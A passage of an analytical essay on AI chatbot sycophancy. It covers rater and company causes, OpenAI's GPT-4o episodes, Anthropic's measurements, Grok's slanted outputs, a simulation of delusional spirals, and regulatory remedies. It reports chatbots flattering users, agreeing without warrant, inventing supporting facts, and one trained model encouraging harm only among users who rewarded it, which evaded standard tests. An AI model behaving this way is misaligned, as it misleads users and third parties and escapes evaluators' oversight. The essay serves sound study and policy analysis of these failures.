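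Telling the model to consider whether the profile was relevant before answering reversed only part of the increase in sycophancy. On a scale where 100 means no sycophancy, GPT‑5.4 mini scored 99.5 with no personal information, 20 with the profile, and 48 with the profile and the instruction.

Profiles don't always make a model accept what the user says. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models profiles that listed traits such as age, education and personality, but no opinions on the question. An AI judge then compared each answer with one written without a profile. If profiles made no difference, the judge would pick the personalised answer half the time.

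When users asked for personal advice, the personalised answer was rated as more emotionally validating 66% of the time, but as more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 27% of the time. So the models became warmer but also challenged the user more. In moral disputes they became warmer, but their acceptance of the user's framing did not change. In debates, where the user said only that they strongly agreed or disagreed, the personalised answer was more open to the user's position 70% of the time. Neutral text with no personal relevance had no such effect.

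Kelley and Riedl think a profile strengthens whatever role the model is playing, so that a model acting as an adviser uses it to diagnose the problem, while one acting as a debating partner uses it to get along with the user. The advice result may have a simpler explanation, because the researchers had cut each request down to its central question, and the profile may have been the only material the models had for questioning the user's account. Either way, a company that tests its memory feature only on requests for advice could conclude that the feature makes the chatbot more independent.

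This evidence does not show that users want a chatbot with memory to agree with them more. They may want memory because they are tired of repeating themselves, and get the extra agreement as a side effect. When Wang and colleagues asked people to rate how useful the answers were, the ratings did not track the changes in the models' behaviour.

### How much comes from users, companies and accidents

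No study has followed a preference from raters to a commercial chatbot, so these percentages can't be added up into shares of the blame. Such shares would overlap anyway. In the simple training example, with HH-RLHF's raters and hard training, the rate of agreement rose from 30% to 68%. It would fall by 38 points if raters stopped favouring unwarranted agreement, by 31 if the company trained gently, and by 36 if it switched to Community Alignment's ratings.

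There is better evidence on companies' procedures than on users' preferences. Researchers have separately changed the source of the training pairs, the rubric and the profile while holding everything else fixed, and each change altered the model's behaviour. Nobody has done the equivalent for users by training the same model in the same way on ratings from people who like agreement less. Raters' choices show a modest preference for unwarranted agreement in two datasets and almost none in a third. That preference is enough to start pushing a model towards sycophancy, but not enough to determine how sycophantic it becomes.

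Much of what these experiments found looks accidental on the company's part. OLMo's developers wanted better answers, and a company that asks for supportiveness probably wants kindness. Such accidents would not disappear if users' tastes changed, because they don't depend on anyone rewarding agreement. Training on thumbs-up ratings, by contrast, depends on users' preferences, which the company has chosen to use in training.

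The balance probably also differs between companies. A company that relies heavily on user ratings will pass on more of its customers' tastes, including those of small groups, while one that relies on AI graders and AI-written data will pass on less of their taste and more of its own mistakes. Outsiders usually can't tell which approach a company favours, because commercial developers seldom publish their data, their rubrics or the weight they give each signal.

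## What companies chose, release by release and company by company

Companies seldom explain how they trained a particular chatbot. OpenAI is a partial exception. After the public found its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o too agreeable, the company published two accounts of what went wrong, and many employees talked to reporters. Four months later OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o with a less agreeable model. Some users found it not agreeable enough and demanded the old one back.

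### The update OpenAI withdrew

In its short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had been trying to improve the model's default personality and had relied too much on short-term feedback, without allowing for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second account, from 2 May, describes an accident caused by a combination of changes, which were meant to make better use of feedback, improve the chatbot's memory and add fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

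If short-term feedback was the problem, OpenAI gave people what they liked in the moment and misjudged what they would want after a few weeks. If the combination was the problem, the company made an engineering mistake that had less to do with users. The best outside account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), supports the first explanation more. This *New York Times* investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff who analyzed the update concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

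OpenAI had made many versions of the update. It picked the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried them on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Returning takes more effort than clicking a thumbs-up, so it is better evidence of demand than a rating. But the versions also differed in science, coding and what the company called intuition, and any of these could have brought people back.

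The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, saying that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. If the employees are right, managers knew about the sycophancy before the launch. Either way, they put the user data ahead of their staff's judgement. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had had one since 2022.

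The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly proposed a café that sold soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The people who complained may not have been typical, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users. Users may also enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after several answers, or find it embarrassing once everybody can see that the chatbot flatters everyone. If most users still liked HH, OpenAI gave up some usage to protect its reputation or its users. If they were getting tired of it, HH was already too agreeable to maximise profit. Three days is too short to tell, because few subscribers would have had time to cancel.

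OpenAI has some of the data needed to find out. It could check whether the test users' higher rate of return faded over their days with HH. A better experiment would have kept some consenting users on HH for several months and compared their renewals with those of people on the old version. It would also have used a second version of HH, identical except that it left out the thumbs-up signal, to separate the appeal of flattery from that of better coding.

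After the withdrawal, ChatGPT was still more sycophantic than OpenAI wanted. The restored version, called GG, dated from late March, and chief executive Sam Altman had said that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Sycophancy can therefore persist even when a company wants to remove it, if removing it quickly would make the product worse in other ways.

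### How user preferences made GPT‑4o popular

OpenAI had relied on users' preferences to train GPT‑4o since before its first release. Schechner, Jin and Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* (reposted by Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*) that ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day which of two answers they preferred, and that OpenAI trained on the results. Employees called the method "local user preference optimization".

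Early versions that relied heavily on this method did not do much better on internal tests of science or reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on LM Arena, the model-comparison website formerly called Chatbot Arena, it did far better than expected. It also produced what one person who worked on it called a "wow" increase in daily users. This is stronger evidence of demand than the test of HH, because greater ability seems a less likely explanation. Users may still have been responding to warmth, better formatting or a livelier style, since the method rewards whatever people pick, not just agreement.

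Some staff had warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI says that after the April update it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. In December 2025, with Google catching up, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman said the company balances such feedback with expert review and extensive testing. OpenAI's willingness to rely on users' tastes changed over those eight months, though the tastes themselves presumably stayed much the same.

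### The return of GPT‑4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT‑5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable", and removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours after overwhelming requests from paying customers.

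This is the clearest case of customers getting a more agreeable model by asking for it, though it is less clear that agreement was what they wanted. OpenAI (2026) says that subscribers wanted more time to move creative work to the new model and preferred GPT‑4o's conversational style and warmth. People who had talked to one chatbot every day for months may also have missed its manner simply because it was familiar. In Myra Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement raised people's ratings and a warm tone hardly did, but those participants had no long relationship with the chatbot.

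OpenAI gave in only partly, keeping GPT‑5 as the default and offering GPT‑4o only to subscribers. It later used their feedback to change the personality of GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. On 13 February 2026 it removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that some users revolted again, partly because they found the newer model cold, but OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

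The 0.1% figure understates how many people wanted GPT‑4o. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could select a model. If 5% of users were subscribers, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The other users might have liked GPT‑4o too. With more than 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

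That still looks like a strong preference among a small minority. When Conlon and Schwardmann's participants used GPT‑4o and GPT‑5.2 without knowing which was which, they preferred GPT‑5.2. But they were making economic decisions, and OpenAI had by then made its newer models warmer.

Removing GPT‑4o gave OpenAI a chance to measure how much users valued it. OpenAI could compare subscribers who chose GPT‑4o every day with those who used ChatGPT just as much but chose GPT‑5.2, and see which group cancelled at a higher rate after 13 February. To separate the effect of agreement from that of familiarity, it could then compare people who had used GPT‑4o for equally long, since they would have had equal time to get attached to it. It could check whether those who had received more unwarranted agreement were more likely to cancel.

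Business customers kept access to GPT-4o for longer. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they could use it until 3 April in chatbots they had customised. Developers lost the ChatGPT version on 17 February, but the original May 2024 version was scheduled to stay available to them until 23 October, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. These customers had built the model into their own systems and needed time to replace it, so their longer access is weak evidence of whether they valued its agreeableness.

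### 102 models from 17 companies

OpenAI's decisions might have been unusual, so Conlon and Schwardmann compared its models with those of 16 other companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. They sent each model the opening messages from their experiment and had an AI grader count the arguments in each reply.

All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Each also agreed with users more than it disagreed, and flattered them more than it criticised them, on average. Since 2024 the share of supporting arguments has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which could easily be chance. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 1.6 points a year either way, so a steady rise of more than about 1.3 points a year is unlikely. Adding one instruction raised the share by 15 points in the study's experiment.

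The companies may be less alike than these results suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann gave every model the same system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, which they wrote to imitate products like ChatGPT. The results therefore wouldn't show whether a company uses its own system prompt to make its consumer chatbot more or less agreeable. In 27% of cases, the grader found no arguments on either side, and they counted these as an even split, which pulls every model's score towards 50%. The comparison would also miss a version like HH, which was available for only a few days.

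The companies could be similar because they serve the same customers or because they train their models in similar ways. Developers sometimes train on answers written by one another's models, so 17 companies can make the same mistake without any of them studying what users want.

The lack of a trend helps a little in choosing between these explanations. Training methods changed a great deal after 2024, especially once models began to reason at length before answering. If those methods determined how much a chatbot agrees, the amount of agreement should probably have changed too. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested three models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings, and the share of supporting arguments differed by only a few points, in no consistent direction. Stable demand would fit these results, but so would a tendency that every model picks up early from human writing.

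Comparing companies with different kinds of customers is a better test. Some of the 17 sell a chatbot to the public, while others mainly give their models away or sell them to developers. If consumer demand determines how sycophantic models are, the companies with the most consumers should have the most sycophantic models, at least in their consumer products. Where a company's revenue comes from should make little difference if the cause is shared training.

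### What Anthropic found in its users' conversations

Anthropic has published figures on how often its model Claude is sycophantic in real use. It took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about what to do in their own lives. An automated grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

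Only 12% of the conversations about personal guidance were about relationships, but at these rates they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The typical faults were deciding that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and helping people see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness.

Anthropic found that people pushed back on Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% elsewhere, and that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. But the extra pushback explains very little of the difference between topics. It would raise the sycophancy rate for relationships by only about half a percentage point, and that rate was 16 points above average. A more promising explanation is that Claude hears only the user's side of the story and can't ask the partner what happened.

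All these users were talking to Anthropic's models, so the company's general approach to training can't explain why sycophancy rates differ between spirituality and tax questions. People may want more support in some conversations than in others. Claude may also have less evidence to set against the user's view, especially when the subject is God or a marriage. Both would produce high rates on the same topics, but researchers could tell them apart by looking at relationship questions with a checkable answer, such as what a divorce court is likely to decide. The rate should stay high on those questions if people want support whenever they talk about relationships, and fall if the lack of evidence is to blame.

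Anthropic decided to reduce sycophancy about relationships first because that topic produced the most sycophantic conversations. It studied how people had pushed back, for example by criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and trained its next models on invented scenarios based on these patterns. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which an older Claude had been sycophantic. It presented the older model's replies as their own, which makes it harder for them to respond differently. Claude Opus 4.7 halved the rate of sycophancy about relationships and also improved on topics that the scenarios had not covered.

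The comparison calls for caution because the two models also differed in other ways, and because the grader was another Claude model, which may have had some of the faults it was meant to detect. The test was also deliberately difficult, so its results aren't rates for ordinary conversations. Even so, Anthropic seems to have had considerable room to reduce agreement before its users' tastes changed. To find out whether this cost it money, the company would need to track return visits and renewals before and after the new model, and compare people who ask about relationships with people who mostly use Claude for code.

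### Leaderboards, subscriptions, business customers and advertising

The evidence for a pressure toward sycophancy is strongest for competition to rank highly on LM Arena, which earns companies no money directly, though critics often blame the way companies earn their money. In his December 2025 memo, Altman gave topping LM Arena as an example of what better use of user signals should achieve, according to the *Journal* report that Low reposted. The site's voters slightly preferred unwarranted agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, so a company that trains its models to win there has a small incentive to make them agree too much.

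It is harder to show that leaderboards have made chatbots more sycophantic. GPT‑4o's early success on LM Arena encouraged OpenAI to keep training on user preferences, but the company was also watching its own rising count of daily users. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison, which includes OpenAI models from well after the memo, shows no general increase in sycophancy. Either OpenAI used the signals without making its models more sycophantic, or the effect was too small or too limited to personal matters for a test about economic decisions to detect.

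Subscriptions gave GPT‑4o's admirers some power, since the users who regained access to it in August were paying customers. They changed which models OpenAI offered and, by the company's account, influenced the personality of later models. OpenAI is still under pressure to keep its subscribers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that losing subscribers remained a problem.

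In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Google had just attracted many people with a popular image generator, so the slow growth may not have been due to GPT‑5's colder manner. OpenAI's plans for reaching the goal included making ChatGPT faster and better at images.

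Daily use is a doubtful measure of what people want, because a company that counts visits can't distinguish satisfied users from those who can't stop. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The chatbot may have harmed them, or lonely people may have used it more.

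Business customers might push companies away from sycophancy, because a firm that buys an assistant is harmed by its mistakes. By 2026 OpenAI wanted more of these customers. DT Next's *High-wire act* quotes Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, telling employees that "we really have to nail productivity" to catch up with competitors such as Anthropic. Anthropic has been especially successful with businesses and has also worked hard to reduce sycophancy, which fits the theory. But it developed its first test for sycophancy in 2022, before it had released a chatbot to the public, so its customers can't have been the original reason. With only one company as an example, there is no way to separate its customers' influence from its founders' interests.

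Advertising can't have caused the GPT‑4o episodes. OpenAI was still developing its advertising in December 2025, when it postponed that work to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*. People worry about advertising more than any other incentive, perhaps because of what happened with social media. A company that sells ads earns more when people stay longer, unlike one that charges a flat fee. Expected advertising revenue might have made a large audience more valuable to OpenAI, but so would expected subscriptions.

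If a company shows advertisements to some chatbot users and not others, researchers could directly test whether advertising makes the chatbot more agreeable. They could ask both versions the same questions before and after the advertisements are introduced. If only the version with advertisements became more agreeable, advertising would be the likely cause. If the company uses one model for everybody, both versions would change together, and researchers would need to compare them with a competitor's chatbot that has no advertising.

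### Grok and its owner

None of these incentives involves an owner who wants to promote their own views. Elon Musk is the closest equivalent to a newspaper owner. His company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and has offered it on his social network, X. Three episodes in 2025 led people to suspect that Musk's opinions were shaping Grok's answers. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a post by the blogger varunprajan, treats all three as settings that the company can adjust. The episodes look less alike when slant is distinguished from agreement with the user.

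In May 2025 Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. Users had given no sign of wanting to hear this, so it was not sycophancy and is hard to blame on demand. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, but did not name the person. The slant therefore came from inside the company. Musk, its owner, had often raised the subject himself, but that does not prove the change came from him.

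In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed instructions to, among other things, reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not be afraid of offending people. If xAI is right, this was partly sycophancy, since users who posted extremist remarks got extremist replies. But the company chose both instructions, and the second would tend to move Grok's answers in the same direction for every user.

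Later in the year, Grok praised Musk to a ridiculous degree. This looks like a clear case of a chatbot favoring its owner, but Musk said that users had manipulated it with their questions. An easy test would be to ask the same leading questions about other famous people, to see whether Grok praises anyone the user seems to admire, which would be sycophancy, or only Musk, which would be a slant toward its owner.

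These brief failures don't show how Grok answers ordinary political questions. *AI Pandering* (2026) audited Grok and ChatGPT. AI models played users with different politics and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views.

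Grok therefore seems to agree with people who disagree with its owner's politics, which an owner with a message should dislike. The same audit found this behaviour in ChatGPT, which has a different owner, so Musk's politics are not needed to explain it. Grok could still have a slant, because in the equation for a chatbot's answer, a high value of s (pandering) doesn't rule out a strong push from the owner, which is part of μ.

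Comparing two chatbots makes the slant easier to measure, because researchers don't have to settle what the evidence supports. Suppose they ask how serious a problem election fraud is, from 0 to 100, and ChatGPT answers 20 to a left-wing user and 60 to a right-wing one, while Grok answers 35 and 75. Both change their answers by 40 points to suit the user, so they are equally sycophantic. But Grok's answers are 15 points higher for each user, which is the difference in slant between the two companies. That difference doesn't show which of them is closer to the truth. The audit's conversation logs are public, so someone could attempt this calculation on its three topics.

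Even a consistent difference wouldn't prove that Musk was responsible. Grok's users may be more conservative than ChatGPT's, and xAI might choose a conservative default to attract more of them, as a newspaper would in a conservative town. Gentzkow and Shapiro addressed this problem by comparing newspapers that had the same owner but different readers. The nearest equivalent for Grok would be to compare the version on X with the version that businesses use in their own products. If xAI were following its audience on X, the conservative lean should be weaker in the business version. If the lean were equally strong in both, the politics of X's users would be a poor explanation, although shared training could produce that result without anyone at xAI intending it.

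## What each answer implies for policy

Long before anyone had good evidence, American regulators had to decide whether owners or readers shape the news. In 1945 the Supreme Court argued that the public is more likely to reach right conclusions by hearing many voices than by letting an authority choose. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, limited how many outlets one company could own. It explained in 2003 that it had traditionally assumed outlets reflect their owners' views, so more owners would mean more viewpoints. Gentzkow and Shapiro quote the FCC's admission that it believed this "even without the benefit of conclusive empirical evidence". The two earlier studies they list covered ten and six newspapers.

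Their own study of more than 400 newspapers weakened the assumption that owners shape the news. If owners mostly follow their readers, splitting up a newspaper chain will change little of what its papers print. The takeovers by Sinclair and Vincent Bolloré partly restored the assumption, since both changed the news a good deal. But a cap on the number of outlets treats all large owners alike, and not all of them change the news as much as Sinclair did. A regulator could instead examine each buyer, but then it would be deciding which owners have acceptable opinions, a power governments can easily abuse.

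Ownership rules for chatbot companies might add variety in slant but would do little about sycophancy. If ten separately owned companies all sell chatbots that agree with the user, someone who consults all ten will mostly hear their own opinion.

### Eight remedies and four causes

The right remedy for sycophancy depends on its cause. Users may enjoy agreement, or they may want accuracy and take agreement as a sign that an answer is accurate. A company may deliberately pursue something other than profit, such as a record number of daily users. Or training may go wrong without anyone noticing. The table shows how eight remedies would likely affect sycophancy in each case. These are predictions, because hardly anyone has tested the remedies on real products.

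| Remedy | Users enjoy agreement | Users take agreement for accuracy | Company pursues another goal | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More competition | Rises if companies were holding back | Could rise or fall | Falls if users notice | Falls if users notice |
| Limits on training with user approval | Falls somewhat | Falls | Falls if the goal is popularity | Falls if ratings caused the error |
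| Published sycophancy tests | Little change | Falls | Falls if bad scores embarrass the company | Falls |
| Outside audits | Little change | Little change | Falls | Falls |
| Warnings | Little change | Falls somewhat | Little change | Little change |
| User settings | Falls for some users, rises for others | Falls if users choose accuracy | Falls for users who opt out | Little change |
| Liability for harm | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls if the company can find the error |
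| Limits on advertising | Falls if agreement prolongs use | Falls if agreement prolongs use | Falls if the goal is a bigger audience for advertisers | No change |

### Competition

Competition pushes companies towards the profit-maximising level of agreement, which can mean more sycophancy or less. Suppose users enjoy agreement and the most profitable level, s\*, is 0.4. A company without rivals might hold its chatbot at 0.2 on principle and lose only the people who would rather have no chatbot than that one. If a rival then offers 0.4, the company will lose customers until it raises its own chatbot's level to match. If a training error had instead left the company's chatbot at 0.6, the same rival would win customers until the company corrected the error.

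Competition may have pushed OpenAI towards a more agreeable chatbot when Google was catching up and OpenAI took a renewed interest in user signals. But competition can only make chatbots more or less sycophantic if users notice the difference, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants hardly reacted when a chatbot became much more sycophantic. Competition may also split the market, so that the people who most want agreement get a chatbot designed for them.

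The outcome is harder to predict when users take agreement as a sign of accuracy. If they judge two chatbots by their own beliefs, they will choose the more agreeable one, and competition will make sycophancy worse. But if two conflicting answers prompt them to look up which is right, a company has more to lose from a wrong answer that agrees with the user.

### Training rules, tests and audits

A ban on training with thumbs-up ratings would have removed one cause of the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update. It might not have stopped the launch, because OpenAI also compared finished versions of the model by how often test users came back. If users enjoy agreement, a company that can't train on their approval can still select for agreement through these comparisons. Extending the ban to the comparisons would make it hard for companies to learn what customers think of anything, including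 errors and unfair criticism.

A narrower rule could let companies train on ratings only from people who had seen the correct answer. That would suit users who want accuracy, but it works only for questions with a known answer. No rule about ratings would have helped the developers of OLMo 3, because their model became more sycophantic due to a contrast between two AI models' answers, which nobody had rated.

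Published tests do the most good where companies make their chatbots sycophantic by mistake, since a company is unlikely to correct something it hasn't measured. They would also help users who take agreement for accuracy, especially if companies published how often their chatbots are right on each subject. Users who enjoy agreement might ignore the scores or use them to find the most agreeable chatbot.

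The scores would mean little unless testers used the consumer product, with its memory switched on, and asked each question as users with opposite views. Testers should also count unwarranted criticism, or a company could get a perfect score with a chatbot that contradicts everybody. Companies will train their models to do well on any published test, so testers would have to keep some questions secret. Even then, a test could miss harm to small groups. Williams and colleagues' model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the 2% of users who rewarded it, and standard tests missed this.

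Auditors can find out why a chatbot is sycophantic, which nobody can learn from its answers alone. They could read the rubrics used to judge answers, check how much weight user ratings carry, and see whether staff had warned managers before a release. An audit would help a company find a mistake it had made, or make it explain why it had ignored its own staff. But if sycophancy is profitable and legal, an audit will only confirm that.

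### Warnings and delusional spirals

A warning that chatbots tend to agree with people won't deter someone who enjoys the agreement. It should help people who want accuracy, because they can then give agreement less weight. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test how much it helps. They wanted to explain how someone can come to believe something outlandish through long conversations with a chatbot. One of their examples is Eugene Torres, an accountant who became convinced that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but the delusion continued.

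The simulated user starts out undecided between two possibilities, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round she voices one of these opinions, and the more she believes it, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one gives her a fact that supports what she just said, inventing one if neither does. She assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief by the rules of probability. Each fact changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it.

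Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Very few users became 99% sure of the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was sycophantic in every response. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one response out of ten misled more users than the impartial one.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts made these spirals rarer but did not end them, because it could still choose which facts to mention. Only 40% of the facts support the falsehood, but 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), a chatbot with two facts to choose from will have at least one that supports it.

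Warned users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how sycophantic it was from its answers. They did much better than unwarned users, but when 10% to 50% of the chatbot's responses were sycophantic, they still fell into spirals more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, they noticed the bias and discounted its answers. A sycophantic chatbot that used only true facts misled warned users more often than one that made things up, probably because its bias was harder to detect.

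The simulation shows that spirals can happen to a reasonable person, but not how often they do. The simulated user has no friends, doctor or newspaper to consult, and real people who have them may be harder to mislead. Chandra and colleagues cite a test by Fanous and colleagues as evidence that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. That range is probably too high for this purpose because, as Iyer explains, the test also counted cases in which the chatbot gave way to a user who was right.

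Chatbots could cause rare but severe harm even if their average effects on people's choices look benign. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 1,510 people, ordinary chatbots reduced disagreement and made people slightly more accurate. But if chatbots led one user in 1,000 into a delusion, the experiment would include only one or two such users, and a three-minute chat would probably be too short to show it. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

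The averages are a reason not to treat every agreeable answer as dangerous. Companies still have reason to watch for signs of delusion in long conversations because of the rare cases, and they can do this without making the chatbot blunter for everyone.

### Settings, liability and advertising

Settings let people choose how much a chatbot agrees with them, which is useful if some want more agreement than others. They also let someone decide while calm to hear criticism during the next quarrel. OpenAI already offers settings for warmth and enthusiasm, but these concern the chatbot's manner rather than how far its answers move from the evidence. A setting also can't correct an error that the company doesn't know about. And people who mistake agreement for accuracy might try a more accurate setting and judge it worse because it contradicts them.

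Holding companies liable for the harm sycophancy causes makes it less profitable, whatever made it profitable in the first place. Suppose a more agreeable chatbot brings in an extra $2 a year per user but causes an average of $3 of harm to users and the people around them. The company gains $2 per user if it pays for none of the harm and loses $1 if it pays for all of it. Liability also gives the company a reason to look for training errors before they hurt someone.

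A court needs evidence that the chatbot's agreement caused a particular injury. A family with months of transcripts may be able to provide that, and Chandra and colleagues cite a count of five wrongful-death lawsuits linked to delusional spirals. But someone who lost a friend over bad advice will rarely sue. Liability would therefore do more about the gravest harms than about everyday flattery. Fear of lawsuits over support that ended badly could also make companies too cautious, since people can hardly sue over support they never got.

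Limits on advertising would reduce sycophancy only if agreement prolongs conversations, and it did not noticeably do so in Naveed and Fain's experiment. Such limits might also leave fewer people with free access to a good chatbot. A ban on training models to prolong conversations would address the same worry more directly and would also cover companies that sell subscriptions.

### Is reducing agreement paternalism?

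If adults enjoy agreement and choose it, a government that restricts it overrules them about their own conversations. That objection to regulation is much weaker if they want accuracy. Someone who trusts a wrong answer about a tax rule because it matches their own guess was trying to pay the right tax. Reducing sycophancy helps that person get what they wanted, much as inspecting a shop's scales helps customers get the weight they paid for.

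The hard case for policy is a user who is still glad that a chatbot agreed with them after learning they were wrong. For example, someone who got a chatbot's support after a quarrel may admit a month later that they were partly to blame, and still be glad of the support. Preventing the chatbot from giving that support would be paternalistic. To find out how common such cases are, researchers could show people their old conversations next to less agreeable versions and ask which they would rather have had. The answers could mislead, because a chatbot's agreement may have kept some people from discovering that they were wrong.

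The user's approval also doesn't settle whether sycophancy is acceptable when it harms other people. A friend who never gets an apology took no part in the conversation and can't switch to a different chatbot. Some limits would be justified even on agreement that users fully endorse if it harms third parties, for example by making users less willing to apologise, as in Myra Cheng and colleagues' experiments. But nobody knows how large that harm is.

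If governments do nothing, companies decide how much a chatbot agrees with its users, usually without telling them. A rule that made accuracy the default and let adults ask for more support would reduce sycophancy and still leave them a choice. The case for free choice is weaker for children, which may be why most of the new American laws protect minors.

### What governments have done

In December 2025 a group of state and territorial attorneys general (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about sycophantic and delusional outputs. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the members. The attorneys general blamed sycophancy partly on training error, arguing that a company can cause it unintentionally by giving thumbs-up ratings too much influence. They also blamed company choice, classing sycophancy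 as a "dark pattern", a design that undermines people's autonomy, for example to keep them using a product.

Their 16 demands address both causes. To prevent errors, they asked for safety tests before release, recall procedures, and training on sycophancy for the people who rate answers. To change companies' choices, they asked companies to keep revenue out of safety decisions and to judge executives partly on safety. They also asked for outside audits and a permanent on-screen warning about harmful outputs.

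The attorneys general could not create new duties by letter, but they argued that companies might already be breaking laws on defective products and deceptive practices. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

New state laws mostly concern companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with the user. Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to take reasonable measures to protect minors from "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". The word "designed" implies a deliberate choice, so a company whose chatbot flattered teenagers because of a badly worded rubric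 could argue that the praise wasn't designed for either purpose. The clause also covers only praise, so it wouldn't stop a chatbot from telling a 15-year-old that a conspiracy theory is true.

Oregon's law takes effect on the same day. It requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*) and lets individuals sue for damages (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Like Washington's, it treats dependence mainly as something companies build into the product.

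California's first AI companion law, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosure and helping users in a crisis, according to FPF's *The Rest of the West*. The state went further in September 2026, and Levy reports that developers there must now assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. This approach does not depend on what causes sycophancy, because an auditor can find both accidents and deliberate decisions.

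New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans 12 kinds of features for users under 18. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) lists flattery among them. The attorney general can sue companies that break the law, and the penalties include shutting down the chatbot. Brinsa adds that the law can reach general-purpose assistants, and that companies must give every user the child's version until they establish that the user is an adult. The law may therefore also reduce flattery for adults who would rather not prove their age.

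Washington also requires a notice that the chatbot is not human, every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. These notices may discourage attachment, but they don't cover the chatbot's tendency to agree with users, so they don't help people who take agreement as a sign of accuracy.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend the distortion, but the word "purposefully" suggests that the technique itself must be deliberate. The ban would therefore be hard to apply to sycophancy that arose by accident.

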